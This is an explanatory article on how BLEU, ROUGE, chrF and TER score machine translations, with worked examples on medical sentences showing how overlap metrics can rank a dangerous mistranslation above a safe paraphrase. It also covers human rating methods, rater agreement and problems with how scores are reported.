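# BLEU and ROUGE as measures of translation quality in medical and other high-stakes text

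## What a translation score is meant to stand in for

BLEU and ROUGE are automatic scores for machine-produced text. Each counts the words and word sequences that the machine's text shares with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. BLEU dates from 2002 and is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because the score takes the place of a human judge. ROUGE followed in 2004 as a score for summaries, and researchers have since applied it to translations as well. Both give a number between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. Readers of medical, legal and safety text may act on a single figure or a single "not", so it matters a good deal which errors these scores can detect.

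Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. The source is the original text, and the candidate is the machine translation being tested. The reference translation, or reference, is a human translation of the source that evaluators use as a standard of comparison. Evaluators divide the text into segments, which may be sentences or paragraphs, and score the candidate segment by segment or over a whole test set. BLEU, ROUGE and the other overlap metrics compare the candidate with the reference and do not use the source.

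The reference is one acceptable translation among many, and it is not always the best one. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a large yearly comparison of translation systems. In 2025, human raters placed the reference in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A year later, ten language pairs had no human reference. For these, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) picked the most promising output from seven translation models and used it as a "pseudo-reference". Where the selection went wrong, human raters scored the result up to 17 points out of 100 below the strongest competing systems. An overlap score against a pseudo-reference measures how closely a translation resembles another machine's output, including any mistakes in it.

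### Why anyone automates the judgement

Human rating is slow. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators as they marked errors in Japanese translations of English paragraphs and scored each translation. They averaged 78 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 54 seconds when they saw three side by side. In a smaller trial, a different group of raters needed two and a half minutes or more.

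Comparing 18 systems on 200 segments, with two raters for every translation, takes 7,200 ratings, or 108 hours of work at the fastest of these speeds, for a single language pair. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports pay of $27.50 to $37.50 an hour for linguists with biomedical experience. At those rates, the wages come to roughly $3,000 to $4,000. BLEU can score the same translations in seconds at almost no cost, so a developer who changes a system every day can score each new version.

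WMT also lacks the resources to have people rate everything. Its 2025 round included 60 systems, and the organisers used automatic scores other than BLEU to choose about 18 per language pair for human rating. For most languages, they combined learned metrics, which are neural networks that predict translation quality, with LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to grade a translation. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that those tools work, they used only chrF++, an overlap metric that matches characters as well as words.

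Researchers still use BLEU as a quick check of progress. In their biomedical study, Zouhar and colleagues say the field is moving away from it, but they used it to see whether extra training had improved the translation models in their experiments.

### What human raters do

People have rated machine translations since the 1960s, and *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces how the methods have changed. WMT's first shared tasks, in 2006 and 2007, asked raters to score adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps) and fluency (how grammatical it is). From 2008, raters instead ranked competing translations, which took less effort and produced better agreement. In 2017, WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which the rater gives each translation one score from 0 to 100.

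Direct assessment is fast, but a single score does not show where the errors are. It also tends to reward fluency, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can score well. On English–German data from 2023, direct assessment placed the professional human translation in the second group of systems, while annotators who marked individual errors ranked it clearly first.

Those annotators were using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A trained annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category (mistranslation, omission, terminology, grammar and so on) and a severity. In the simplest form of the usual scheme, a major error costs 5 points and a minor one costs 1:

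MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

A reader would notice a minor error without being misled, while a major error changes the meaning or makes it hard to recover. For biomedical text, Zouhar and colleagues also asked for neutral remarks, which carry no penalty, and critical errors, which make a text unusable and could harm people or equipment. The MQM penalty grows with length, so a segment with two major errors scores −10 and the same segment repeated twice scores −20. MQM also needs specialists, who can cost twice as much as ordinary translators, and Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it costs up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment.

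Their own proposal, error span annotation (ESA), is a compromise. The rater marks errors as minor or major, without sorting them into categories, and then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. One of their examples is a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard. The German version mistranslated "collards" as "cabbages" and "chard" as "lard", and the rater gave it 17.

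WMT used ESA for most languages in 2025. The 2026 contrastive version shows the rater several translations at once and ties scores to how much correction a translation needs. A translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, one between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one at 20 or below needs to be completely retranslated.

### How far raters agree

In the contrastive trial, two raters of the same translation differed on average by 17 to 20 points out of 100, about the width of one band on that scale. When a single rater scored the same translation twice, the scores were 8 to 14 points apart. Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced MQM annotators to redo part of a WMT test, and the new team marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with the original team's 3.37.

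In an October 2026 study from Apple, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao checked this much more widely. They compared independent human ratings of web text in 70 language pairs, and of WMT data from 2023 and 2025. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, alpha must be at least 0.667 to support even a tentative conclusion. Human raters fell short of this for nearly all language pairs and kinds of text, though the researchers acknowledge that the threshold may be too strict for such a subjective task.

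Raters also disagreed about where the errors were. The study measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when each rater's marks match the other's. F1 was 0.51 for the 2023 MQM data and 0.45 for the 2025 ESA data, even though two marks counted as a match if they shared a single character. Agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones, at 0.33 against 0.45 in the MQM data. The exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha passed 0.90 because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the raters gave them zero as instructed.

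This disagreement limits how well any metric can match a human rating. Suppose that each rating is the true quality of a translation plus random error. If two raters correlate at 0.5, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either of them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A metric can therefore correlate with a human rater more strongly than two raters correlate with each other, without being a better judge than a careful human. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that small LLM judges' correlation with human judgements of whole systems exceeded the agreement between human annotators.

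Random error shrinks when scores are averaged. An error of 20 points on one segment becomes about 1.4 points over 200 segments, provided the errors are independent. Random error therefore limits a score's accuracy much more for a single sentence than for a whole system.

### How researchers test a metric

To test a metric, researchers run it on translations that people have already rated and compare its scores with those ratings. WMT (2026) ranks metrics by their correlation with contrastive ESA scores, both at segment level, where each data point is one passage, and at system level, where each data point is one translation system's average score over a whole test set.

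Kendall's tau is a common measure of correlation for this purpose. It ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. Take three translations of one sentence, with invented scores:

| Translation | Human rating (0–100) | Metric score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.42 |
| B | 70 | 0.55 |
| C | 40 | 0.20 |

Three translations, A, B and C, make three pairs. The metric and the rater both rank A and B above C, but the metric ranks B above A and the rater ranks A above B. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and random ordering would give a tau near 0. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the rater, here two of three, or 67%. Without ties, each measure can be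 calculated from the other, so a tau of 0.2 means that the metric orders 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Researchers mostly compare rankings of whole systems by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order. Kocmi and colleagues compared 12 systems and one human translation, which make 78 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers accuracy by 1.28 percentage points. Their repeat of the MQM rating agreed with the original on 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9%), and so did ESA. The repeat used different annotators, who marked less than a sixth as many errors, but the order of the systems stayed mostly the same.

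A metric that does well at system level will not necessarily do well at segment level, or vice versa. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well at system level, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them at segment level.

### Three uses of a score

A developer wants to know which of two systems is better, a hospital wants to know whether a translated leaflet is good enough to hand out, and a reviewer wants to find any sentence in the leaflet that could hurt someone. A score that serves the developer well may be of no use to the reviewer.

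Comparing systems is the easiest of these tasks because it relies on averages, where random errors largely cancel but a consistent bias does not. In the WMT25 results, Kocmi and colleagues found that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. That ranking came mostly from learned metrics and LLM judges, so the risk of bias is not limited to BLEU.

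A good correlation is not enough to certify a translation. Tau depends only on the order of a metric's scores, so it would stay the same if every score were halved. Certification needs a threshold with a fixed meaning, like those provided by the bands of the contrastive ESA scale. A BLEU score of 0.40 has no such fixed meaning, and it can change when the evaluator uses a different but equally good reference.

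To catch a harmful sentence, a score must be sensitive to errors in one segment, and often in one word. The annotation guide in Zouhar and colleagues' biomedical study gives an example of a critical error in which the source reads "Set the device on the highest temperature setting" and the translation has "lowest" instead of "highest". Seven of the translation's eight words match a correct reference, while a harmless paraphrase, "Turn the device up to its maximum temperature", matches on three of eight.

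The faulty sentence might appear in a 100-sentence manual translated by system X, whose sentences share an average of 70% of their words with the reference. System Y's version averages 50%, and readers like it less, so word overlap ranks the two systems in the same order as readers do. But the faulty sentence shares 88% of its words with the reference, well above X's average. An editor who checks only the lowest-scoring sentences will therefore miss the dangerous error and review harmless paraphrases instead.

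Total scores from human annotators can also hide such an error. The biomedical study gave critical errors the same weight as major ones, to stay compatible with older data, so a reversed temperature counts no more than five minor style errors. Someone has to read the annotator's list of errors to tell the two cases apart.

Kanojia and colleagues found the same weakness of averages with real documents. Their software chose translations using a learned metric that needs no reference, and subtracted a penalty for text in the wrong language. When they removed the penalty, 162 of the 3,277 chosen documents were detected as being in the wrong language, yet the average score improved by 0.05 on a 25-point scale. BLEU would catch this error if it had a proper reference, because fluent Russian shares hardly any words with a Kazakh reference. But a translation that gave the wrong dose in otherwise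 correct Kazakh would still share nearly all its words with the reference.

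## How BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 and ROUGE are computed

Both scores can be worked out by hand on a short sentence. Take an invented instruction from a medicine leaflet, with a reference translation of 11 words and two machine translations:

- Reference: take one tablet twice a day and do not drink alcohol
- Candidate A: take one tablet twice a day and do drink alcohol
- Candidate B: swallow a pill two times daily and avoid alcohol

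Candidate A has 10 words and leaves out "not", which turns a warning into an instruction to drink. Candidate B has 9 words and shares few of them with the reference, but a patient could follow it safely.

### Counting matches

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu of IBM based BLEU on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. All ten words of Candidate A occur in the reference, so its one-word precision is 10/10. Only three of Candidate B's nine words do ("a", "and" and "alcohol"), so its precision is 3/9.

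Simple precision can give a poor translation a perfect score. In an example from the original BLEU paper, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "the cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls to 2/7.

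BLEU repeats the count for runs of two, three and four words. Candidate A omits "not", which puts "do" next to "drink", a pair that the reference does not contain. As a result, one of the nine bigrams, two of the eight trigrams and two of the seven 4-grams do not match the reference.

| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 |
| Candidate B | 3/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 |

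One-word precision ignores word order, and longer n-grams capture it only within a span of up to four words. BLEU doesn't check where in the sentence a match occurs. It also gives every n-gram of the same length the same weight, so "do not drink" counts as much as "tablet twice a".

### The brevity penalty and the final score

Precision covers only the words that are present, so a candidate can raise it by leaving things out. The two words "drink alcohol", offered as a translation of the whole instruction, would have perfect one-word and two-word precision. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

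BP = 1 if c ≥ r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

The penalty is exp(1 − 11/10) = 0.905 for Candidate A and exp(1 − 11/9) = 0.801 for Candidate B. For "drink alcohol" alone it is 0.011. A candidate longer than the reference gets no penalty, because its extra words already lower its precision. Since the penalty depends only on length, Candidate A would have the same 0.905 whichever single word it had dropped, and it would have no penalty if it had a wrong word in place of "not".

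The last step multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions, where p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for bigrams and so on:

BLEU-n = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For Candidate A, BLEU-4 is 0.905 × (1 × 0.889 × 0.75 × 0.714)^(1/4), which is 0.905 × 0.831 = 0.75. A geometric mean falls further than an ordinary average when one of its terms is low, and it is zero when any term is zero. Candidate B has no matching bigram, so its BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are zero.

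| | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (dangerous) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Candidate B (safe) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four versions give the dangerous sentence the higher score, partly because BLEU penalises any rewording. But BLEU also misranks errors in sentences that otherwise keep the reference's wording. A third candidate that drops "and" instead of "not" would read "take one tablet twice a day do not drink alcohol". This is clumsy but safe, yet its BLEU-4 is 0.71, lower than Candidate A's 0.75. Because "and" is nearer the middle of the sentence, dropping it breaks three 4-grams, while dropping "not" breaks two.

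### BLEU-2 is not the bigram precision

The n in BLEU-n is the length of the longest n-gram that the score includes. The score is cumulative, so BLEU-2 combines unigram (one-word) and bigram (two-word) precision. Candidate A has a bigram precision of 0.89 and a BLEU-2 of 0.85.

The gap is much wider on a real test set. sacreBLEU, a free scoring program, prints the four precisions beside the final score. In one example from its documentation, a translation of WMT's 2017 English–German test set has precisions of 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 and no brevity penalty. These give cumulative scores of 54.4 for BLEU-1, 38.0 for BLEU-2, 27.8 for BLEU-3 and 20.8 for BLEU-4. Plain "BLEU" nearly always means BLEU-4, so a reader who mistakes a BLEU-1 of 54 for an ordinary BLEU score will think the system is far better than it is.

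The choice of n also affects whether BLEU correlates better with adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) or with fluency. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, compared BLEU with human ratings for a small sample of eight Chinese–English systems from 2003. BLEU-1, which ignores word order, correlated more strongly with adequacy than BLEU-4 did (0.86 against 0.77), and the margins of error did not overlap. BLEU-4 correlated more strongly with fluency (0.86 against 0.81), but those margins overlapped.

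### Whole test sets and single sentences

BLEU is a score for a whole test set. The program adds up the matches, totals and lengths from all sentences, then applies the formula once. Suppose the tablet instruction appears twice in a leaflet, and the system translates it once as Candidate A and once as Candidate B. The pooled precisions are 13/19, 8/17, 6/15 and 5/13, and the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 22/19) = 0.854. BLEU-4 is therefore 0.40, whereas the average of the two separate scores is 0.38.

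Pooling gives long sentences more weight than short ones, because they contain more n-grams. The brevity penalty also uses total length, so one extra word elsewhere in the leaflet cancels the length penalty for a missing "not".

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, showed how unevenly a pooled score responds to one bad sentence. When they deleted a Japanese–English system's translation of the last sentence in the test set, its BLEU score stayed at 25.5. Replacing that translation with one word repeated 10,000 times lowered the score to 18.7, because all those words entered the pooled totals, although a reader would count either change as one lost sentence.

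Scoring a single sentence brings a different difficulty. Many acceptable sentences have no 4-gram in common with the reference, and one zero wipes out the score. Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values, and there are several ways to do it. The rules in sacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, the file that contains its BLEU code, give these results for Candidate B:

| Smoothing rule | What it does | BLEU-4 of Candidate B |
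|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves zeros as they are | 0 |
| Floor | Replaces each zero count with 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Exponential (the default) | Replaces successive zero counts with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.050 |
| Add-one | Adds 1 to the matches and to the total for bigrams and longer | 0.128 |

The add-one rule comes from Lin and Och. It gives Candidate B five times the score that the floor rule does. Candidate A has no zeros, so the first three rules leave its score at 0.75, while add-one raises it to 0.77. None of the rules changes the order of the two candidates.

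Very short sentences, which are common on drug labels and warning signs, need a further setting. "Do not crush" has three words and therefore no 4-gram, so by default sacreBLEU gives it a score of 0 when it is scored alone, even if it is a perfect translation. SacreBLEU warns users who score single sentences to switch on an option called effective order, which limits the calculation to the n-gram lengths that the candidate can contain. The score then becomes 1.

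### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin designed ROUGE for summaries, where the main worry is that something important is missing. It therefore began with recall, which divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference. BLEU divides them by the number in the candidate. Researchers now report ROUGE as recall, as precision or as F1, a balance of the two:

ROUGE-N recall (R) = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

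ROUGE-N precision (P) = matching n-grams / n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams. Unlike BLEU-2, ROUGE-2 includes no single words.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Recall is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the candidate. For Candidate A, the LCS is the whole candidate, 10 words, so recall is 10/11, precision is 10/10 and F1 is 0.95. For Candidate B, the LCS is "a … and … alcohol", so recall is 3/11, precision is 3/9 and F1 is 0.30.

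| | ROUGE-1 (F1) | ROUGE-2 (F1) | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (dangerous) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Candidate B (safe) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L agree here because the shared words are in the same order as in the reference, but they differ when the order changes. Lin and Och use the reference "police killed the gunman". Against it, "police kill the gunman" has a ROUGE-L of 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" has 0.5. Changing the latter to "the gunman killed police" would leave its ROUGE-L at 0.5 but raise its ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 to a perfect 1, even though the sentence reverses who killed whom.

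A paper that reports ROUGE should state which form it used. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) point out in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that recall alone may not penalise a text for being too long. For example, suppose a translation adds two words to the reference and reads "take one tablet twice a day and do not drink alcohol or water". Its ROUGE-1 recall is 1 because no reference words are missing, and only its precision of 11/13 reflects the harmful addition.

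Lin and Och found some evidence that ROUGE-L suits translation. For each of 872 Chinese sentences, they took 1,024 English versions from a translation system of the time and checked where each metric ranked the human references among them. The references' average position was 211 under ROUGE-L and 237 under smoothed BLEU-4, though the margins of error overlapped. They assumed that human translations are better than the machine's, which was reasonable in 2004, but WMT's recent results show that this is no longer always true.

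### chrF and TER

chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit when two words share a stem, such as "tablet" and "tablets". In sacreBLEU it uses runs of one to six characters, ignores spaces and gives recall more weight than precision. chrF++ adds single words and bigrams.

Translation edit rate, or TER, is the smallest number of edits that would turn the candidate into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, count each word inserted, deleted or substituted, and each block of words moved, as one edit. A lower TER is better. Candidate A needs one insertion, so its TER is 1/11, or 0.09. Candidate B needs nine edits, so its TER is 0.82.

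### Why scores from different papers rarely match

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes BLEU as a family of methods whose settings papers often leave out. Post examined seven well-known papers and could not tell exactly how BLEU was computed in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Tokenisation, the division of text into the units that the program counts as words, causes much of the difficulty in comparing scores. One tokeniser separates a full stop from the word before it, another splits hyphenated compounds, and each choice changes which n-grams can match. Post scored the output of one online translation service with three common treatments of the text. The German–English score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, and the typical spread across 12 language directions was about one point. Marie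 and colleagues got a larger shift by standardising the punctuation and splitting the text more aggressively, which raised a Chinese–English system's score from 36.6 to 39.5 with no change to the translated words.

Capitalization also affects the score. If Candidate A had been identical to the reference except for a capital T in "Take", its BLEU-4 would be 0.89 with case-sensitive scoring and 1 with case ignored. In Post's German–English example, ignoring case raised the score from 33.0 to 34.2.

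The number of references can also change the score. With several references, an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate. The online service's English–Finnish output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. The effect is larger for the tablet instruction. Adding a second reference, "swallow one pill twice daily and avoid alcohol", raises Candidate B's BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.34. Candidate A, the dangerous sentence, stays at 0.75 and still ranks first.

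Japanese and Chinese are written without spaces between words, so the scoring program has to split the text into words. In sacreBLEU's documentation, one Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with a tokeniser made for Japanese. The default leaves long stretches of text in one piece, and these match only if they are identical. sacreBLEU does not detect the target language, so it switches to the Japanese tokeniser only when the user names the language.

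Tokenisation can also inflate the BLEU score of text full of codes and symbols. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores a line of glosses (written labels for signs) in which many of the labels end in an asterisk. The default tokeniser splits off the asterisks, and BLEU then counts them as matching words. The line scores 25.6 this way, compared with 10.2 when the labels stay whole.

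Even test sets with the same name may differ. WMT's 2014 English–German test set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and Post found that many researchers did not know this.

These details matter more because many papers copy scores from earlier work instead of scoring every system themselves. Marie and colleagues checked 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that copying was rare before 2015 but occurred in nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020. Almost all the papers reported BLEU, and 74% used only BLEU.

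Post wrote sacreBLEU to solve this problem. It takes plain text, applies its own tokenisation to both candidate and reference, and downloads the standard test sets so that users do not alter the references. It prints a signature with each score that records the number of references, the treatment of case, the tokeniser, the smoothing rule and the software version. Two BLEU scores are comparable if they have the same signature and come from the same test set. The program also computes chrF and TER, whose settings need the same care. For example, it ignores case in TER by default, whereas Snover and colleagues counted a wrong capital as an edit.

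### What a "good" BLEU score is worth

A common rule of thumb is that a translation with a BLEU score above 30 is understandable and one with a score above 50 is good and fluent. By that rule, Candidate A, which scores 75, is good and fluent, and Candidate B is not understandable.

The rule is not much better for whole test sets. Under identical settings, the online service in Post's comparison scored 17.9 from English into Latvian and 32.0 into Russian. These scores depend on the quality of the translations, the grammar of each language and the difficulty of each test set, and the score alone can't be used to separate these effects. Test sets with four references, such as the Arabic–English and Chinese–English sets Post mentions, produced scores in the high 40s and low 50s partly because they offered more ways to match. Snover and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the output of such automatic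 measures "is not meaningful except to compare one system against another".

Chance can account for a good part of a one-point gain in BLEU, which a common rule of thumb treats as a real improvement. In an example from sacreBLEU's documentation, a score of 26.6 has a margin of error of 0.6 points either way. A significance test estimates how easily a difference could have arisen from the choice of test sentences, but it cannot correct a bias in the metric. Marie and colleagues describe two Japanese–English systems from WMT 2020, where NiuTrans led Tohoku-AIP-NTT by a statistically significant 1.1 BLEU points. The two systems' chrF scores did not differ significantly, and human raters ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

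An absolute BLEU score is more useful for detecting faults. If a system that normally scores around 30 suddenly scores 2, the likely causes are output in the wrong language, a reference file misaligned with the translations, or the wrong tokeniser, and a few minutes' reading will show which.

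## What happens when a correct translation uses different words

Most sentences have many correct translations, but most test sets contain only one of them. If a sentence has five places where a translator could choose among three acceptable wordings, it has 3⁵ = 243 correct versions, even without changes to the word order. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that BLEU was designed for several references and large documents, while the WMT test sets of the time supplied one reference. An overlap metric counts every departure from that reference as a fault, even a change of punctuation. BLEU, for example, penalises a translation that uses a pair of parentheses where the reference uses a pair of commas, even if both are correct. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) calls this a critical shortcoming for scoring large language models (LLMs).

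### What each kind of rewording costs

Suppose the reference is "the nurse must check the dose before each injection". Each of these invented candidates would lead a nurse or patient to do the same thing:

| Change | Candidate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | the nurse must verify the dose before each injection | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Word order | before each injection the nurse must check the dose | 0.75 | 0.67 |
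| Passive voice | the dose must be checked by the nurse before each injection | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Plain language | your nurse has to make sure the amount is right before every shot | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The table uses sacreBLEU's default smoothing, without which the last two BLEU scores would be zero.

A synonym in the middle of the sentence breaks every n-gram that contains it, including four of the six 4-grams. Any other substitute in that position, even "skip", would lower the score by the same amount. ROUGE-L loses only the one word. Word order affects ROUGE-L more than BLEU. Moving "before each injection" to the front leaves only six words in the same order as the reference, but BLEU falls less because both halves of the sentence stay intact. The passive version changes the verb, adds two words and swaps the positions of the nurse and the dose. The plain-language version keeps only "nurse",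 "the" and "before".

A hospital that wants leaflets in plain language needs the kind of translation in the last row. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested something similar. They had LLMs translate 504 English items into each of five languages, with and without an instruction about audience and tone. One instruction was to produce a fairy tale in simple language suitable for children. For models with at least 12 billion parameters, the instructions raised an LLM judge's average rating of the translations by 2.6 points out of 100, and its rating of their fit to the audience by 10.2. But scores on the overlap metric chrF++ fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points, depending on the language, and scores on XCOMET-XL, a learned metric, also fell. The study did not include patient leaflets or report BLEU, and the instructions made much less difference to how-to texts than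 to conversation, so the drop for medical instructions could be smaller.

For BLEU itself, there is a controlled test from sign-language translation, where a system turns video into written text. Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, took the output of four systems on 642 German weather-forecast sentences and had an LLM paraphrase it. They then scored both versions against the same references:

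| System | BLEU, original | BLEU, paraphrased | ROUGE-L, original | ROUGE-L, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 | 12.7 | 50.3 | 40.5 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 47.9 | 38.0 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 9.3 | 43.2 | 35.3 |
| Signformer | 14.8 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 27.7 |

Paraphrasing cut each system's BLEU score by more than half and its ROUGE-L score by about a fifth. Scores from BLEURT, a learned metric, were slightly higher for all four paraphrased sets than for the originals, which suggests that the paraphrases kept the meaning. LLM judges also mostly preferred the paraphrases, although the researchers warn that LLMs may favour text written by other LLMs.

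### Scrambled sentences with the same score

BLEU also penalizes some bad translations too little. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed this in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* by counting the ways to shuffle a translation without lowering its score.

A candidate of k words has k − 1 pairs of neighbouring words. If b of those pairs match the reference, the other k − 1 − b do not, and the sentence can be cut at each of them. That leaves k − b pieces. No matching n-gram crosses a cut, so BLEU gives at least the same score to every order of the pieces:

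Number of orders = (k − b)!

Their example comes from a 2005 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. The candidate translation has 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its 17 neighbouring pairs match the reference translations. Splitting it at the seven pairs that don't match gives eight pieces, including "Appeared calm", "to the American plane" and "to Miami, Florida". These can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders without lowering the BLEU score. One order begins "which will he was, when taken". No reader would find them all equally good, so a BLEU score cannot guarantee a particular level of quality.

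The number of possible orders falls quickly as a candidate shares more word pairs with the reference. A 20-word sentence with 17 matching pairs has only 3! = 6 orders. But a good paraphrase has few matching pairs. The plain-language instruction in the table above has 13 words and no matching pairs, so its words can be arranged in any of 13! (about 6.2 billion) orders without lowering the score.

Current translation systems rarely scramble sentences, so shuffling is now mainly a theoretical worry. A related problem from the same paper still matters in practice. BLEU gives no credit for a word that isn't in the reference, whether the word is right or wrong. In the NIST example, "when" and "taken" match nothing in the reference, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score.

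In the 2005 evaluation, one system wrote that an Iranian official "will not attend" a conference, while the reference used "would boycott". Two judges gave the system's sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. Another system's sentence failed to convey that he was staying away and received 3 and 2. The two sentences had similar numbers of matching n-grams, with 24 single words and twelve 4-grams for the better one and 27 single words and ten 4-grams for the worse.

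### Literal references and paraphrased ones

The choice of reference also matters, because human translators tend to follow the source phrase by phrase and leave traces of its word order and sentence structure in the translation. Linguists call this style translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) argued in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that a literal reference favours systems that also translate literally.

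They tested the idea on 22 English–German systems from WMT 2019. A translation service supplied a second reference, and other linguists paraphrased both references with instructions to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning. The researchers then checked how well BLEU's ranking of the systems agreed with the human ranking under each reference:

| Reference used for BLEU | Human adequacy rating of the reference (0–100) | Kendall's tau with human ranking |
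|---|---|---|
| WMT's original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Both translations together | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | – | 0.79 |
| All four together | – | 0.75 |

The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU put roughly eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order. On the 2018 test set, paraphrasing raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91. The paraphrases made better references even though raters gave them lower marks than the translations. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters gave some of those low marks because a sentence is harder to judge when its structure differs from the source.

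The gain was clearest among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's system first, but it ranked sixth of the top seven by BLEU under the original reference, with 43.6 against the leader's 46.0. Under the paraphrased reference, it ranked first with 15.1. The ranking changed because different n-grams matched. With the original reference, the 4-gram that Facebook's output matched most often was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. With the paraphrase, the most frequent matches were phrases about the content, such as "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

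These results cover one language pair, and not every metric improved. The tau for TER stayed at 0.71. The scores against the paraphrased references were also close together. Facebook's lead over the next system was only 0.2 points, less than the usual margin of error for a BLEU score.

### What extra references repair

A second reference helps a candidate that resembles it. Adding the passive sentence about the nurse as a reference would raise the passive candidate's BLEU from 0.21 to 1. The plain-language candidate would stay at 0.04, because the new reference adds no matches with its wording.

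Extra references also raise the scores of whole test sets. Yazdani and colleagues tested four systems against eleven references, the original and ten paraphrases of it, and obtained BLEU scores of 18.6 to 34.2, higher than the systems had scored with one reference.

A higher score is not necessarily more accurate. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, using both translations gave a tau of 0.75, below the 0.76 for the second translation alone. Two literal references share the same bias. Adding the paraphrases to them changed little, because most n-grams that match a paraphrase already match a literal reference. Keeping only the higher-rated translation of each sentence worked better, giving a tau of 0.78.

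With several reference translations, a candidate can also combine words that do not belong together. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that if one reference has "carry" and another has "take", a translation containing both words gets credit for both, although they translate the same source word.

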